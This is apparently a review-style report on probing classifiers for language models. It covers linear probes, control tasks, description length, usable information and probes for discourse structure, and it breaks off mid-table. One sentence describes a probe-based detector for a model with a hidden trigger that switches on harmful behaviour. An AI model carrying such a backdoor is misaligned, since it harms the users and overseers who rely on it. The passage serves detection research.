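# Probing language models for discourse, factual knowledge and hierarchical reasoning

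## What a probe is and why it was turned to meaning

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text from a language model's internal activations. Training the probe doesn't change the language model, and the probe's score on new examples is evidence about what the model computes before producing its output. The method dates from about 2015, when computational linguists used it to study grammar, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, or whether it is singular or plural. Later studies used it to look for links between the sentences of a text, facts about the world and the steps of an argument. These are harder to detect, and a good score on them is harder to interpret.

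### From tokens to hidden states

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and at this stage the list for "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or loans. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. Inside each layer an attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their result to what was there before. Write hₗ for the vector at one position after layer l, aₗ for the output of the attention step and mₗ for the output of the feed-forward network. Then, leaving out some rescaling,

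hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

The vector hₗ is the hidden state of that token at that layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that unrolling the formula shows that a hidden state is the original lookup vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. By the middle layers, "bank" in a text about loans has a quite different hidden state from "bank" in a text about rivers. The word "activations" covers hidden states and other internal values, such as aₗ and mₗ. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

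The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so a paragraph of a hundred tokens yields 3,200 hidden states and about 13 million numbers, far too many to read by eye. The choice of token position also matters, because in models that generate text, attention reaches only backwards, and only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole text. Google's BERT, the usual subject of early probing, is an encoder, a different kind of transformer in which attention runs in both directions.

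### Training a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) gives the standard definition of a probe. An original model f maps a text x to an output, and its layer l produces the internal representation fₗ(x). The probe is a second function g that maps fₗ(x) to a property z. Researchers fit g on its own set of labelled texts and keep f's weights frozen.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, followed this procedure on 25 models to find where a model represents a word's identity (*walk* and *walked* are the same verb) and its inflection (*walked* and *jumped* are both past tense). They ran sentences in which linguists had labelled every word through each frozen model and stored the target word's hidden state at every layer. If the tokenizer had split the word, they used the last fragment. They used 70% of the items for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for testing.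 They trained separate probes for each layer to see how accuracy changed with depth. Accuracy for inflection was 0.9 to 1.0 in every layer. Accuracy for word identity was 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers and fell in later ones, in one model from 0.9 to 0.3.

Those figures come from linear probes, which use only a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. For a yes-or-no label the usual form is

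p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. Training finds the w and b that give the right labels on the training items.

An invented example with two coordinates instead of 4,096 shows how this works. Suppose the training words and their hidden states are *walked* (2.0, 1.0), *jumped* (1.5, 0.5), *walk* (0.5, 1.5) and *jump* (0.0, 1.0), and that fitting gives w = (1, −1) and b = 0. The probe then subtracts the second coordinate from the first. Both past forms score 1, for a probability of 0.73, and both present forms score −1, for 0.27. The test is on words that the probe has not met:

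| Held-out word | Hidden state | Score | Probability of past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| climbed | (1.8, 1.2) | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| sang | (1.1, 1.2) | −0.1 | 0.48 |
| climb | (0.8, 1.2) | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| sing | (0.4, 1.3) | −0.9 | 0.29 |

With the cut-off at 0.5, the probe gets three words right and misses *sang*, so its accuracy is 75%. But both past forms score higher than both present forms, so the probe's direction is right and only the cut-off is misplaced. AUC measures the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and this probe gets 1.0. When one label dominates, a probe can reach a respectable accuracy by always guessing that label, but this doesn't raise its AUC. Some studies report both figures. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), probes trained on one collection of good and bad sentences and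 tested on another reach an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.99 across six open models.

Some labels are quantities, such as how deeply a bracket is nested or the year a book came out. The probe then outputs a number, and a common measure is the correlation between predicted and true values. A correlation of 1 means a perfect rising straight-line relation, and 0 means no linear relation. Correlation ignores scale, so a probe that always predicted half the true depth would still score 1.

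### Grammar first

Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on the older kind of word vector, which does not change with context. A year later, Shi, Padhi and Knight applied the idea to a neural machine translation system to find out how much syntax it had learned without having any built in. Interest grew sharply after 2019, when Hewitt and Manning's structural probe recovered parts of a sentence's parse tree from BERT.

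*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered the syntactic information they were looking for, and where studies reported a location, the best layers were most often in the middle of the stack. The evidence is narrow, though, since 69% of the articles deal only with English and BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results. The review also acknowledges possible publication bias. In behavioural tests, models handle some constructions clearly better than others, yet probe studies succeed about equally often on all of them. If probe success tracked how well a model handles a construction, it should be lower for the constructions that models handle worse.

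Far fewer studies have examined meaning beyond the sentence. *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025) collected 160 studies, of which 113 dealt with syntax, 82 with the meaning of words and sentences, and six with discourse. The review focuses on linguistic knowledge and covers facts and reasoning only briefly, but it reports that RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, learned facts and common sense more slowly than grammar and did not acquire reasoning abilities stably. The balance has since shifted somewhat. The FlashHolmes benchmark, as *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) describes it, has 28 tasks for discourse and 19 for reasoning, compared with 75 for syntax.

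### Why meaning is a harder target

The ending of *walked* shows that it is in the past tense, so a probe could do well on such words from their spelling. The link between two sentences may have no such marker. In "The road was icy. The bus came an hour late," a reader takes the first sentence to explain the second, though no word says so. Changing "icy" to "clear" removes the explanation but leaves the grammar the same. When a text does contain "because", the probe may have learned only to detect that word.

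Other labels depend on information outside the sentence. The location of a key at the end of a story may depend on a sentence two paragraphs earlier, in which somebody put it in a coat. "Lyon is the capital of France" is false but has the same grammar as "Paris is the capital of France", so a hidden state can reflect the difference in truth only if the model learned the fact in training. In a reasoning problem, the label may be an intermediate conclusion that the text never states.

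Tense belongs to a word, so the researcher can probe that word's hidden state, but a causal link between two paragraphs has no token of its own. The researcher can use the last token, an average, or a pair of vectors, but with a bad choice the probe fails just as it would if the information were missing. Belinkov adds that a probe can only find a property that somebody has already defined and annotated. This is a mild restriction for parts of speech but a serious one for discourse, where theories differ on what the relations are. He also notes that control tasks, the usual check on whether a probe is merely memorising, suit labels on single words and are difficult to extend to whole sentences.

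### Probing by classifier and probing by prompt

The literature uses "probing" for two procedures, and López-Otal and colleagues warn readers about this ambiguity. In the procedure described so far, a separate classifier takes the model's activations as input. In the other, the researcher asks the model questions and grades its answers. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a benchmark built on linguistics olympiad problems, includes "knowledge probing" of the second kind, with multiple-choice questions such as whether the language Iquito has tones. Fill-in-the-blank prompts for facts are also of this kind.

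Probing and prompting can give different results. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) compares them on analogies. For rhetorical analogies, probes found information in open models that those models failed to use when prompted, while two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, did as well when prompted (0.90 and 0.91) as the probes did. For analogies between stories, probes and prompted open models did equally poorly. A wrong answer to a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from the activations, and a good probe score doesn't show that the model can answer correctly when prompted. In this report, "probe" on its own always means the classifier.

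### Decodable, simple in form, used

A successful probe can support three different claims, and much of the argument over the method comes from sliding between them.

The weakest claim a probe can support is that the information is *decodable*, meaning that some probe predicts the label from the activations better than stated baselines do. This is a modest finding on its own, because the frozen model computes its hidden states from the text, so they cannot contain more information about the label, in the information-theoretic sense, than the text does. A powerful enough classifier with enough data might have predicted the label from the words alone.

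A linear probe can test whether information is available in a simple form, meaning that a weighted sum is enough to extract it. Li and Subramani examined this by running a small neural network alongside the linear probe. The network did no better on inflection but clearly better on word identity in the deeper layers, which suggests that the information was still there but harder to extract with a weighted sum. How simple the information appears also depends on how the labels are defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes classified discs as black or white with 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy reached 99%. Researchers still disagree about how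 complex a probe should be, so *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports results for linear and non-linear probes side by side.

The strongest claim is that the model *uses* the information, meaning that its output would differ without it. A probe score can't establish this, because later layers may ignore information that an earlier layer encodes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, compared 32 models and found that scores on syntax probes did not explain how well the models distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), linear methods could recover which broader category a concept belongs to in all four models studied, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions they found had little effect on the words the model produced.

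Some uses of a probe don't require showing that the model relies on what the probe finds. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for a model with a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour. A single direction in the hidden states identified triggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99, which is enough for an alarm.

To find out about use, researchers have to interfere with the computation, and they have three main ways of doing it. *Ablation* removes something and looks at what changes. To remove a probe's direction w from a hidden state h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

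h′ = h − ((h·w) / ‖w‖²) w

In the example above, *walked* at (2.0, 1.0) becomes (1.5, 1.5) and *walk* at (0.5, 1.5) becomes (1.0, 1.0). Both now score 0, so the old probe can no longer distinguish the tenses. But the past forms still have larger coordinates on average than the present forms, so a new probe could recover some of the tense information. The common procedure therefore fits a probe, projects out its direction, and repeats.

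*Activation patching* replaces activations from one input with those from another. Suppose a hidden state from a sentence about Paris is placed into a run on a sentence about Rome, and the answer moves from Italy towards France. That hidden state then carried information the model uses. *Steering* adds a vector to the hidden states while the model generates text. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner et al., 2023) computes this vector by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for its opposite, such as "hate" from "love". In the invented example, the average past form minus the average present form is (1.5, −0.5), and adding that to *walk* gives exactly *walked*.

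The results of such interventions also need careful interpretation. Barez and colleagues warn that an ablation may leave a model's behaviour unchanged because the model stores the same information elsewhere, and that a steering vector can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use.

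## Telling what the model encodes from what the probe learns

A probe may predict a word's part of speech with 97% accuracy even if the language model encodes little about grammar. The hidden state of *table* still carries information about which word it belongs to, so the probe can learn from its training examples that *table* is usually a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if hidden states preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. The labels may also be so easy to guess from the text that almost any classifier would score well. Researchers have developed several controls to test for these explanations, but each addresses only part of the problem.

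### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They took a standard collection of English sentences in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags, and they replaced the tags. For each word in the vocabulary they drew one tag at random, in proportion to how common the tags are, and gave it to every occurrence of that word. *Table* might become a verb everywhere, and *the* an adjective. The language model cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can only predict them by recognising the word in the hidden state and memorising its tag. This is a control task, and it gives a second measure alongside accuracy:

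selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Suppose a test set has 1,000 words, 950 of which also occur in the training data, and there are ten equally common tags. On control labels, a probe can only guess the tags of the 50 new words, and would get about five right.

| Invented probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 940 right, 94.0% | 600 + 5 right, 60.5% | 33.5 points |
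| Neural network | 950 right, 95.0% | 900 + 5 right, 90.5% | 4.5 points |

The network is one point more accurate on the real labels, but it memorises so well that its score is weaker evidence of what the hidden states encode.

Hewitt and Liang found much the same with ELMo, a 2018 language model with a lookup layer followed by two layers that use context. On the first of those two layers, a linear probe got 97.2% of real tags and 71.2% of control tags right, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting the 1,000 units to ten lowered accuracy on real tags by 0.1 percentage points and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by switching off random units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

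Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second contextual layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). This is probably because the first layer is closer to the lookup table, so the probe can more easily recognise words and rely on their identity.

The control labels need a pattern that carries over from training to test items. If researchers shuffle labels item by item, no such pattern exists, and even a probe that has memorised its whole training set will score at chance on new items. Selectivity is then just accuracy above chance. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026), which probes for the nationality of the persona a model adopts when writing academic text, uses 100 such shuffles. They soundly test whether a score is due to luck, but they don't measure the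 probe's capacity to memorise.

When labels apply to longer stretches of text, the researcher has to work out what a probe could exploit instead of word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning will produce a right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must be picking up something besides position.

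Control tasks assume that only the probe can learn random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this assumption by replacing the separate classifier with a learned prompt to the language model. This method scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, although the paper's other tests suggested that the method learned little of the task by itself. A pretrained model may be well suited to learning arbitrary associations. If so, low selectivity partly reflects the model and is not enough reason to dismiss a probe.

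### How much data a probe needs

Accuracy measures only how well a probe performs after training. A probe should need only a few examples to learn a label that is clear from the hidden states, whereas it needs many to memorise thousands of unrelated pairs of word and tag. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference by counting the bits that a sender who has the hidden states and the labels needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who has only the hidden states.

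The sender transmits a small first block of labels at a flat rate, which is log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and so on to the end of the data. A label to which the current probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap. The total is

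L = t₁ log₂ K − Σⱼ log₂ p(yⱼ | hⱼ)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, and the sum runs over all later labels yⱼ with their hidden states hⱼ. Each p comes from a probe trained only on the blocks before.

Another example with invented numbers has 1,000 yes-or-no labels. One probe guesses at 0.5 for the first 100 labels, which take 1 bit each to encode. It then gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, so the remaining 900 labels take 0.152 bits each, and the total is 100 + 137 = 237 bits. A second probe guesses at 0.5 for the first 500 labels before it reaches 0.9, for a total of 500 + 76 = 576 bits. The two probes are equally accurate at the end, but the second needed five times as many labels to get there.

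Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo and the part-of-speech task of Hewitt and Liang, with a probe of two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Thousand bits, real tags | Thousand bits, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layer | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

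In the lookup layer, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, presumably because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real one can also depend on the sentence. But the random tags take nearly twice as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy was higher for random tags in eight of them, but description length was never shorter for random tags. A second version of the measure also counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and prunes weights the probe doesn't need. The pruned probes kept 33 to 75 units in each hidden layer for real tags and 137 to 481 for random ones.

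### Untrained models and repeated test items

Researchers can also keep the labels the same and replace the model's weights with random ones. They then run the same texts through the network and train the same probe on the result. The network has learned nothing about language, but the probe can still score surprisingly high. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's lookup vectors, and their linear probe reached 96.3% on parts of speech, compared with 96.6% for the second contextual layer of the trained model. Random weights still blend each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and the probe can learn to use the blend.

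Description length shows a larger gap between trained and random models than accuracy does. For parts of speech, Voita and Titov found 97.8% accuracy with the trained model and 95.7% with a random one, but the description lengths were 192 and 294 thousand bits. For coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing), accuracy was 92.9% with the trained model and 90.7% with the random one, and the description lengths were 51 and 65 thousand bits.

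Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, trace much of the problem to the test data. In edge probing, the probe receives the vectors for one or two phrases, without the rest of the sentence, and must label the phrase or the relation between the pair. Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined 17 datasets for ten such tasks and counted the test items that a classifier could get right by looking up the same phrase in the training data. These made up 98% of test items in one part-of-speech dataset, 71% in one of named people, places and organisations, 37% in one for coreference, and 3% in one for relations between nouns.

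They then removed those items from the tests. With a linear probe on the first of these datasets, BERT now scored 82% and a BERT with random weights scored 17%. On named entities the scores were 88% and 36%. Filtering reduced accuracy more for the random models than for the trained ones in 11 of the 17 datasets, which suggests that probes on random models had relied more on memorization. Other results remained unclear after filtering. On a set of difficult pronouns, where lookup could solve only 29% of items before filtering, the linear probe scored 48% with BERT and 50% with the random version. A probe with a hidden layer scored 60% and 50%.

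Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that description length may be unnecessary for large datasets once repeated items are removed, though they don't extend this to information-theoretic probing in general. Their result also means that repetitive test sets caused part of the earlier alarm about untrained models. But the pronoun results show that a clean test set doesn't guarantee a difference in scores. For a task that depends on meaning, the choice of probe could determine whether there was any result to report.

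### What the wording gives away

A text-only baseline measures how well a classifier can do without the model's activations. It is usually a simple classifier trained on counts of the words and word pairs in a text, with more weight given to rare ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both always guessing the most common label and a classifier trained on the question's text. That classifier also receives features such as the question's length, its number of capitalised words and whether it mentions a year. The paper reports the probe's lead over the stronger of these two baselines.

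A probe's lead over text-only classifiers can be much smaller than its raw score suggests. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probes for the capabilities a user's query calls for, along three axes. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all three right for 94% of queries, but text-only classifiers did so for 83 to 86%. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, the probe fell to 60% and the text-only classifiers to between 36 and 39%. The probe therefore seems to use something beyond surface wording, though it evidently relies on the wording too.

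For some labels, a classifier that sees only the text can do as well as a probe. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trains probes to recognise types of step in models' written reasoning. The probes beat the best text-only classifier overall in all three models. For decomposition, where the model breaks a problem into parts, the text-only classifier did slightly better on one measure, because models introduce that step with stock phrases.

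Like words, a model's own uncertainty can predict a label without a probe. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) found that a hidden-state probe and a measure of the model's uncertainty did almost equally well at predicting whether an irrelevant detail would lower the model's confidence in the right answer. They wrote sets of four physics problems that differ only in one such detail, such as the floor area of a laboratory in a question about kinetic energy, and used a symbolic solver to prove that the detail cannot affect the answer. In that example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly all four times, but the probability it gave to the right answer fell by a factor of 2.8 as the floor area grew from 10 to 80 square metres. They labelled a set sensitive if the probability fell by a factor of about 1.65 or more, and tried to predict this label before the model answered.

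A linear probe on the hidden states at layer 18 reached an AUC of 0.760 over 135 sets, well above a classifier on the prompt's words (0.651) and a probe on the input vectors (0.567). But a classifier trained on how spread out the model's next-token probabilities were reached 0.727. The 95% interval for the difference of 0.033 runs from −0.074 to 0.141, so the data don't show which is better. Layer 18 was also the best of 28 layers, and the interval for its score doesn't account for that choice. Baselines of this kind matter most for probes that predict whether an answer will be correct, because the answer's text could also explain their scores.

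### Holding out whole templates

Many datasets for facts, stories and reasoning consist of templates filled with different names and numbers. A random split puts versions of the same template in both the training and test sets, so a probe can do well by recognising the template. Researchers can avoid this by keeping whole templates, subjects or structures out of training. For instance, *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* trains on each of three prompt families in turn and tests on each of the other two, which makes six comparisons.

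Probes that score well on one dataset often score lower on another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains probes on four models to separate unsafe prompts from harmless ones that sound unsafe. On held-out prompts from the training dataset, the probes reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On a second dataset by other authors, they reached 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text-only classifier. A cut-off that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in the first dataset caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second.

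It can be hard to decide what counts as separate training and test data. Mishra and colleagues always kept the four versions of a problem together, but 71% of their held-out sets still shared a cluster of similar templates with sets in the training data. When they held out whole areas of physics, the AUC was almost unchanged at 0.750, but probes trained on shuffled labels did about as well (p = 0.37), so this test gives no evidence that the probe works in a new area.

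### Can hidden states hold more than the text?

There is a more basic objection to probing, which better baselines alone do not answer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define the aim of a probe as estimating mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the label. With T for the label, R for the hidden states and H for uncertainty in bits,

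I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

That hidden states cannot hold more information about a label than the text does follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem by which computation never adds information. With S for the sentence,

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

If no two sentences give exactly the same hidden states, which is a mild assumption, one could in principle recover the sentence from R, so the two sides are equal. BERT's hidden states then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw sentence. The same is true of any other network that keeps sentences distinct, trained or not, so we would learn something about language from a perfect probe but nothing about BERT.

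Under this definition, any real probe gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter one, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. The definition also gives no reason to penalise memorisation. Pimentel and colleagues note that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, and that remembering words is part of knowing a language. Instead of using control tasks, they measure how much information a hidden state adds to a vector for the word alone. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found the two criteria almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments.

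BERT's gains over word vectors without context were small. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. The word vectors reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT to 0.23, a gain of 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it did better in all eleven, by at most 12%. Some of the part-of-speech gains were negative, as in Turkish, where BERT left 0.36 bits and the word vectors left 0.23. In theory, a negative gain is impossible, because a contextual hidden state also identifies its word. The probes had too little data to extract all the information in the hidden states. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a proper definition of ease of extraction.

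Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed one a few months earlier. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its contents as the plain text does, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For anyone else it is useless. Their definition therefore fixes a set V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Write f[x](y) for the probability that predictor f gives to label y after seeing x. The uncertainty that remains is that of the best predictor in the set:

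H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with seeing nothing, written ∅:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information, so the data-processing inequality no longer applies.

Suppose a vector has two coordinates, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the label is "yes" when they differ. The vector determines the label completely, so the mutual information is one bit. But a linear classifier can get at most three of the four cases right, and a confident mistake on the fourth increases its loss, −log f[x](y), by more than confidence on the other three reduces it. Its average loss is lowest when it gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 in every case, so it finds zero usable bits. If a later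 layer adds a third coordinate that is 1 when the first two differ and 0 otherwise, the mutual information is still one bit, but a linear classifier can now use all of it.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this definition in *Conditional probing* to answer Pimentel and colleagues. Giving every sentence its own serial number would preserve all the information in BERT's hidden states but would not be useful, so probing cannot be meant to measure mutual information. A probe measures how much the model has already done to make the label easy to predict. The type of probe is therefore part of the claim, since "a linear classifier can read this label" is a different hypothesis from "a neural network can read it". *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) draws the same distinction, noting that a highly non-linear encoding can have high total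 but low usable information.

Hewitt and colleagues also improve on simple subtraction of a baseline. Suppose a hidden state encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words. It would score below a plain word vector, and subtraction would make it look worthless. They therefore train one probe on the baseline vector B joined to the hidden state h, and another on B joined to zeros, and compare the two:

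Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

The conditional version measures what the hidden state adds, without penalizing it for what it lacks. In ELMo, plain subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fell from 0.20 to 0.16 bits between the two contextual layers, while the conditional version gave 0.22 and 0.20. In RoBERTa, information from context also lasted into deeper layers than the ordinary method had suggested.

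The concept of usable information answers the objection in principle, but it also limits what we can conclude from a text-only baseline. If a probe beats a classifier trained on word counts, the label is easier to read from the hidden state than from word counts, but a stronger classifier on the same text, such as another language model, might match the probe.

### Controls to look for

The studies in the following sections differ widely in how many of these precautions they take. For any score, it is worth checking:

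- whether the probe beats the most common label and a good text-only classifier, and by how much
- how the same probe does on control labels that it could learn by memorising, or how much data it needs for the real ones
- what it scores on an untrained copy of the model
- whether test items repeat phrases, templates or structures from the training data
- whether a cheaper signal, such as the model's own uncertainty, does as well, with an interval for the difference
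- what type of probe the researchers used, and whether they picked the best layer after seeing the test scores

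## Discourse relations and document structure

To train a probe on discourse, researchers need texts in which people have marked how the parts relate. Most such texts in English follow either Rhetorical Structure Theory or the Penn Discourse Treebank scheme, which differ in what annotators mark.

### Two ways to annotate a text

The linguists William Mann and Sandra Thompson proposed Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) in the 1980s. An RST annotator first cuts the text into elementary discourse units, which are typically clauses, then joins neighbouring units into larger and larger spans until a single tree covers the whole document. At each join, the annotator marks nuclearity. Either one part is the nucleus, which carries the main point, and the other is a satellite that supports it, or both parts are nuclei. The annotator also names the relation between the parts, such as cause, elaboration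 or contrast. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), this choice depends on the writer's intent in adding the clause. The standard English collection, the RST Discourse Treebank, consists of 385 *Wall Street Journal* articles.

The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) covers articles from the same newspaper, but its annotators mark separate relations, each between two stretches of text, without joining them into an overall tree. A relation is explicit if a connective such as "because" or "although" expresses it. It is implicit if there is no connective and the reader has to infer it, in which case the annotator supplies a connective that would fit.

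Here is an invented passage of four units:

> [1] The museum closed its east wing in March. [2] The roof was leaking. [3] The paintings remain on view [4] because the staff moved them to the lobby.

| Parts joined | RST | PDTB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 is the nucleus, 2 a satellite giving the cause | implicit, "because" |
| 3 and 4 | 3 is the nucleus, 4 a satellite giving the cause | explicit, "because" |
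| 1–2 and 3–4 | concession or contrast | implicit, "but" |

By a common informal test, units 1 and 3 are nuclei because they make a fair summary on their own, while 2 and 4 do not. The top of the tree is less clear because the wording allows two readings. If the writer mainly wants to say that the paintings are on view, the closure is a satellite and the relation is concession. If both facts matter equally, both halves are nuclei and the relation is contrast.

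### Early probes

In *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*, Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021) compared seven models on seven discourse tasks. BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA are encoders, GPT-2 is a decoder, and BART and T5 combine the two. All have 12 layers, and all except the smaller ALBERT have about 110 million parameters. Koto and colleagues froze the models and trained a small neural network on the output of each layer. For most tasks, this probe received the average hidden state of each sentence or span, but for BERT and ALBERT it received the hidden state of a special token at the start of the text.

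Three of the tasks came from RST: finding where one unit ends and the next begins, predicting nuclearity, and predicting the relation between two given spans. In the others, the probe had to pick the next sentence from four candidates, put three to seven shuffled sentences back in order, supply a missing connective, or choose between two endings for a story. Five of the tasks use plain accuracy. RoBERTa's scores on these in English, next to what guessing would achieve, were:

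| Task | Guessing | First layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next sentence | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Missing connective | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Nuclearity | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Relation | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Story ending | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

For connectives, nuclearity and relations, the guessing score is the share of examples with the most common label. More than a third of the relations in the treebank are elaboration.

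Choosing the next sentence was easy, and every model scored at least 0.87 in its best layer. Sentence ordering was much harder. No model achieved a rank correlation above 0.43 with the correct order, and scores fell as the number of sentences grew. Topic may explain the difference. In Koto and colleagues' example, the context reports that a ship has capsized, and only one of the four candidates is about a search for missing people, so a probe could pick that sentence by topic alone. Topic doesn't help with ordering, because the shuffled sentences all come from the same article.

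Averaged over all tasks, RoBERTa and BART's encoder scored highest. BART's decoder scored much lower on some tasks. For example, the score for finding unit boundaries fell from 0.62 in the last encoder layer to 0.10 in the first decoder layer. Koto and colleagues suggest that this is because the decoder is mainly used for generating text. They also ran six of the tasks on Chinese and German versions of BERT and five on a Spanish one, and found that scores rose and fell across the layers much as they did in English. But the best German score for connectives was 0.45, barely above the 0.43 that always guessing the most common label would have scored.

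The study has some useful controls. Most of the models are of similar size, repeated runs gave similar scores, and the wrong candidates for the next sentence in the training data did not recur in the test data. It has no control task, untrained model or text-only baseline. RoBERTa's first layer can serve as a rough text-only baseline, since an average of hidden states after one layer probably still reflects little more than which words the text contains. That layer scored 0.55 on relations, and the other eleven layers added only 0.06. BERT's score rose much more, from 0.38 to 0.65, but its probe used only the start token, which has had little chance to gather information after one layer. The steeper rise may therefore reflect when information reaches that token rather than when BERT computes the relation.

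### Trees from attention

Huber and Carenini (2022), in *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tried to recover the discourse tree of a whole document from attention scores, without training a probe. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head assigns every pair of tokens a weight that determines how much one token contributes to the representation of the other. BERT has 144 heads across its layers, and the encoder of the larger BART model has 192.

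Many documents were too long for the models, so Huber and Carenini moved a window over the text one token at a time and averaged the attention scores where windows overlapped. They then scored each pair of discourse units by averaging the scores of all token pairs between the two units, in both directions. Two standard parsing algorithms turned these scores into trees, assuming that units with strong attention between them belong close together. One algorithm builds RST trees of nested spans, and the other builds dependency trees, a simpler form in which each unit except the root is attached to one other unit.

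They did this for every head and compared the results with human annotations in the RST Discourse Treebank and in GUM, a collection of texts from 12 genres. In the table, "spans" measures agreement on the nested spans, and "links" is the percentage of units attached in the right place.

| Source of the tree | Spans, RST Treebank | Links, RST Treebank | Spans, GUM | Links, GUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
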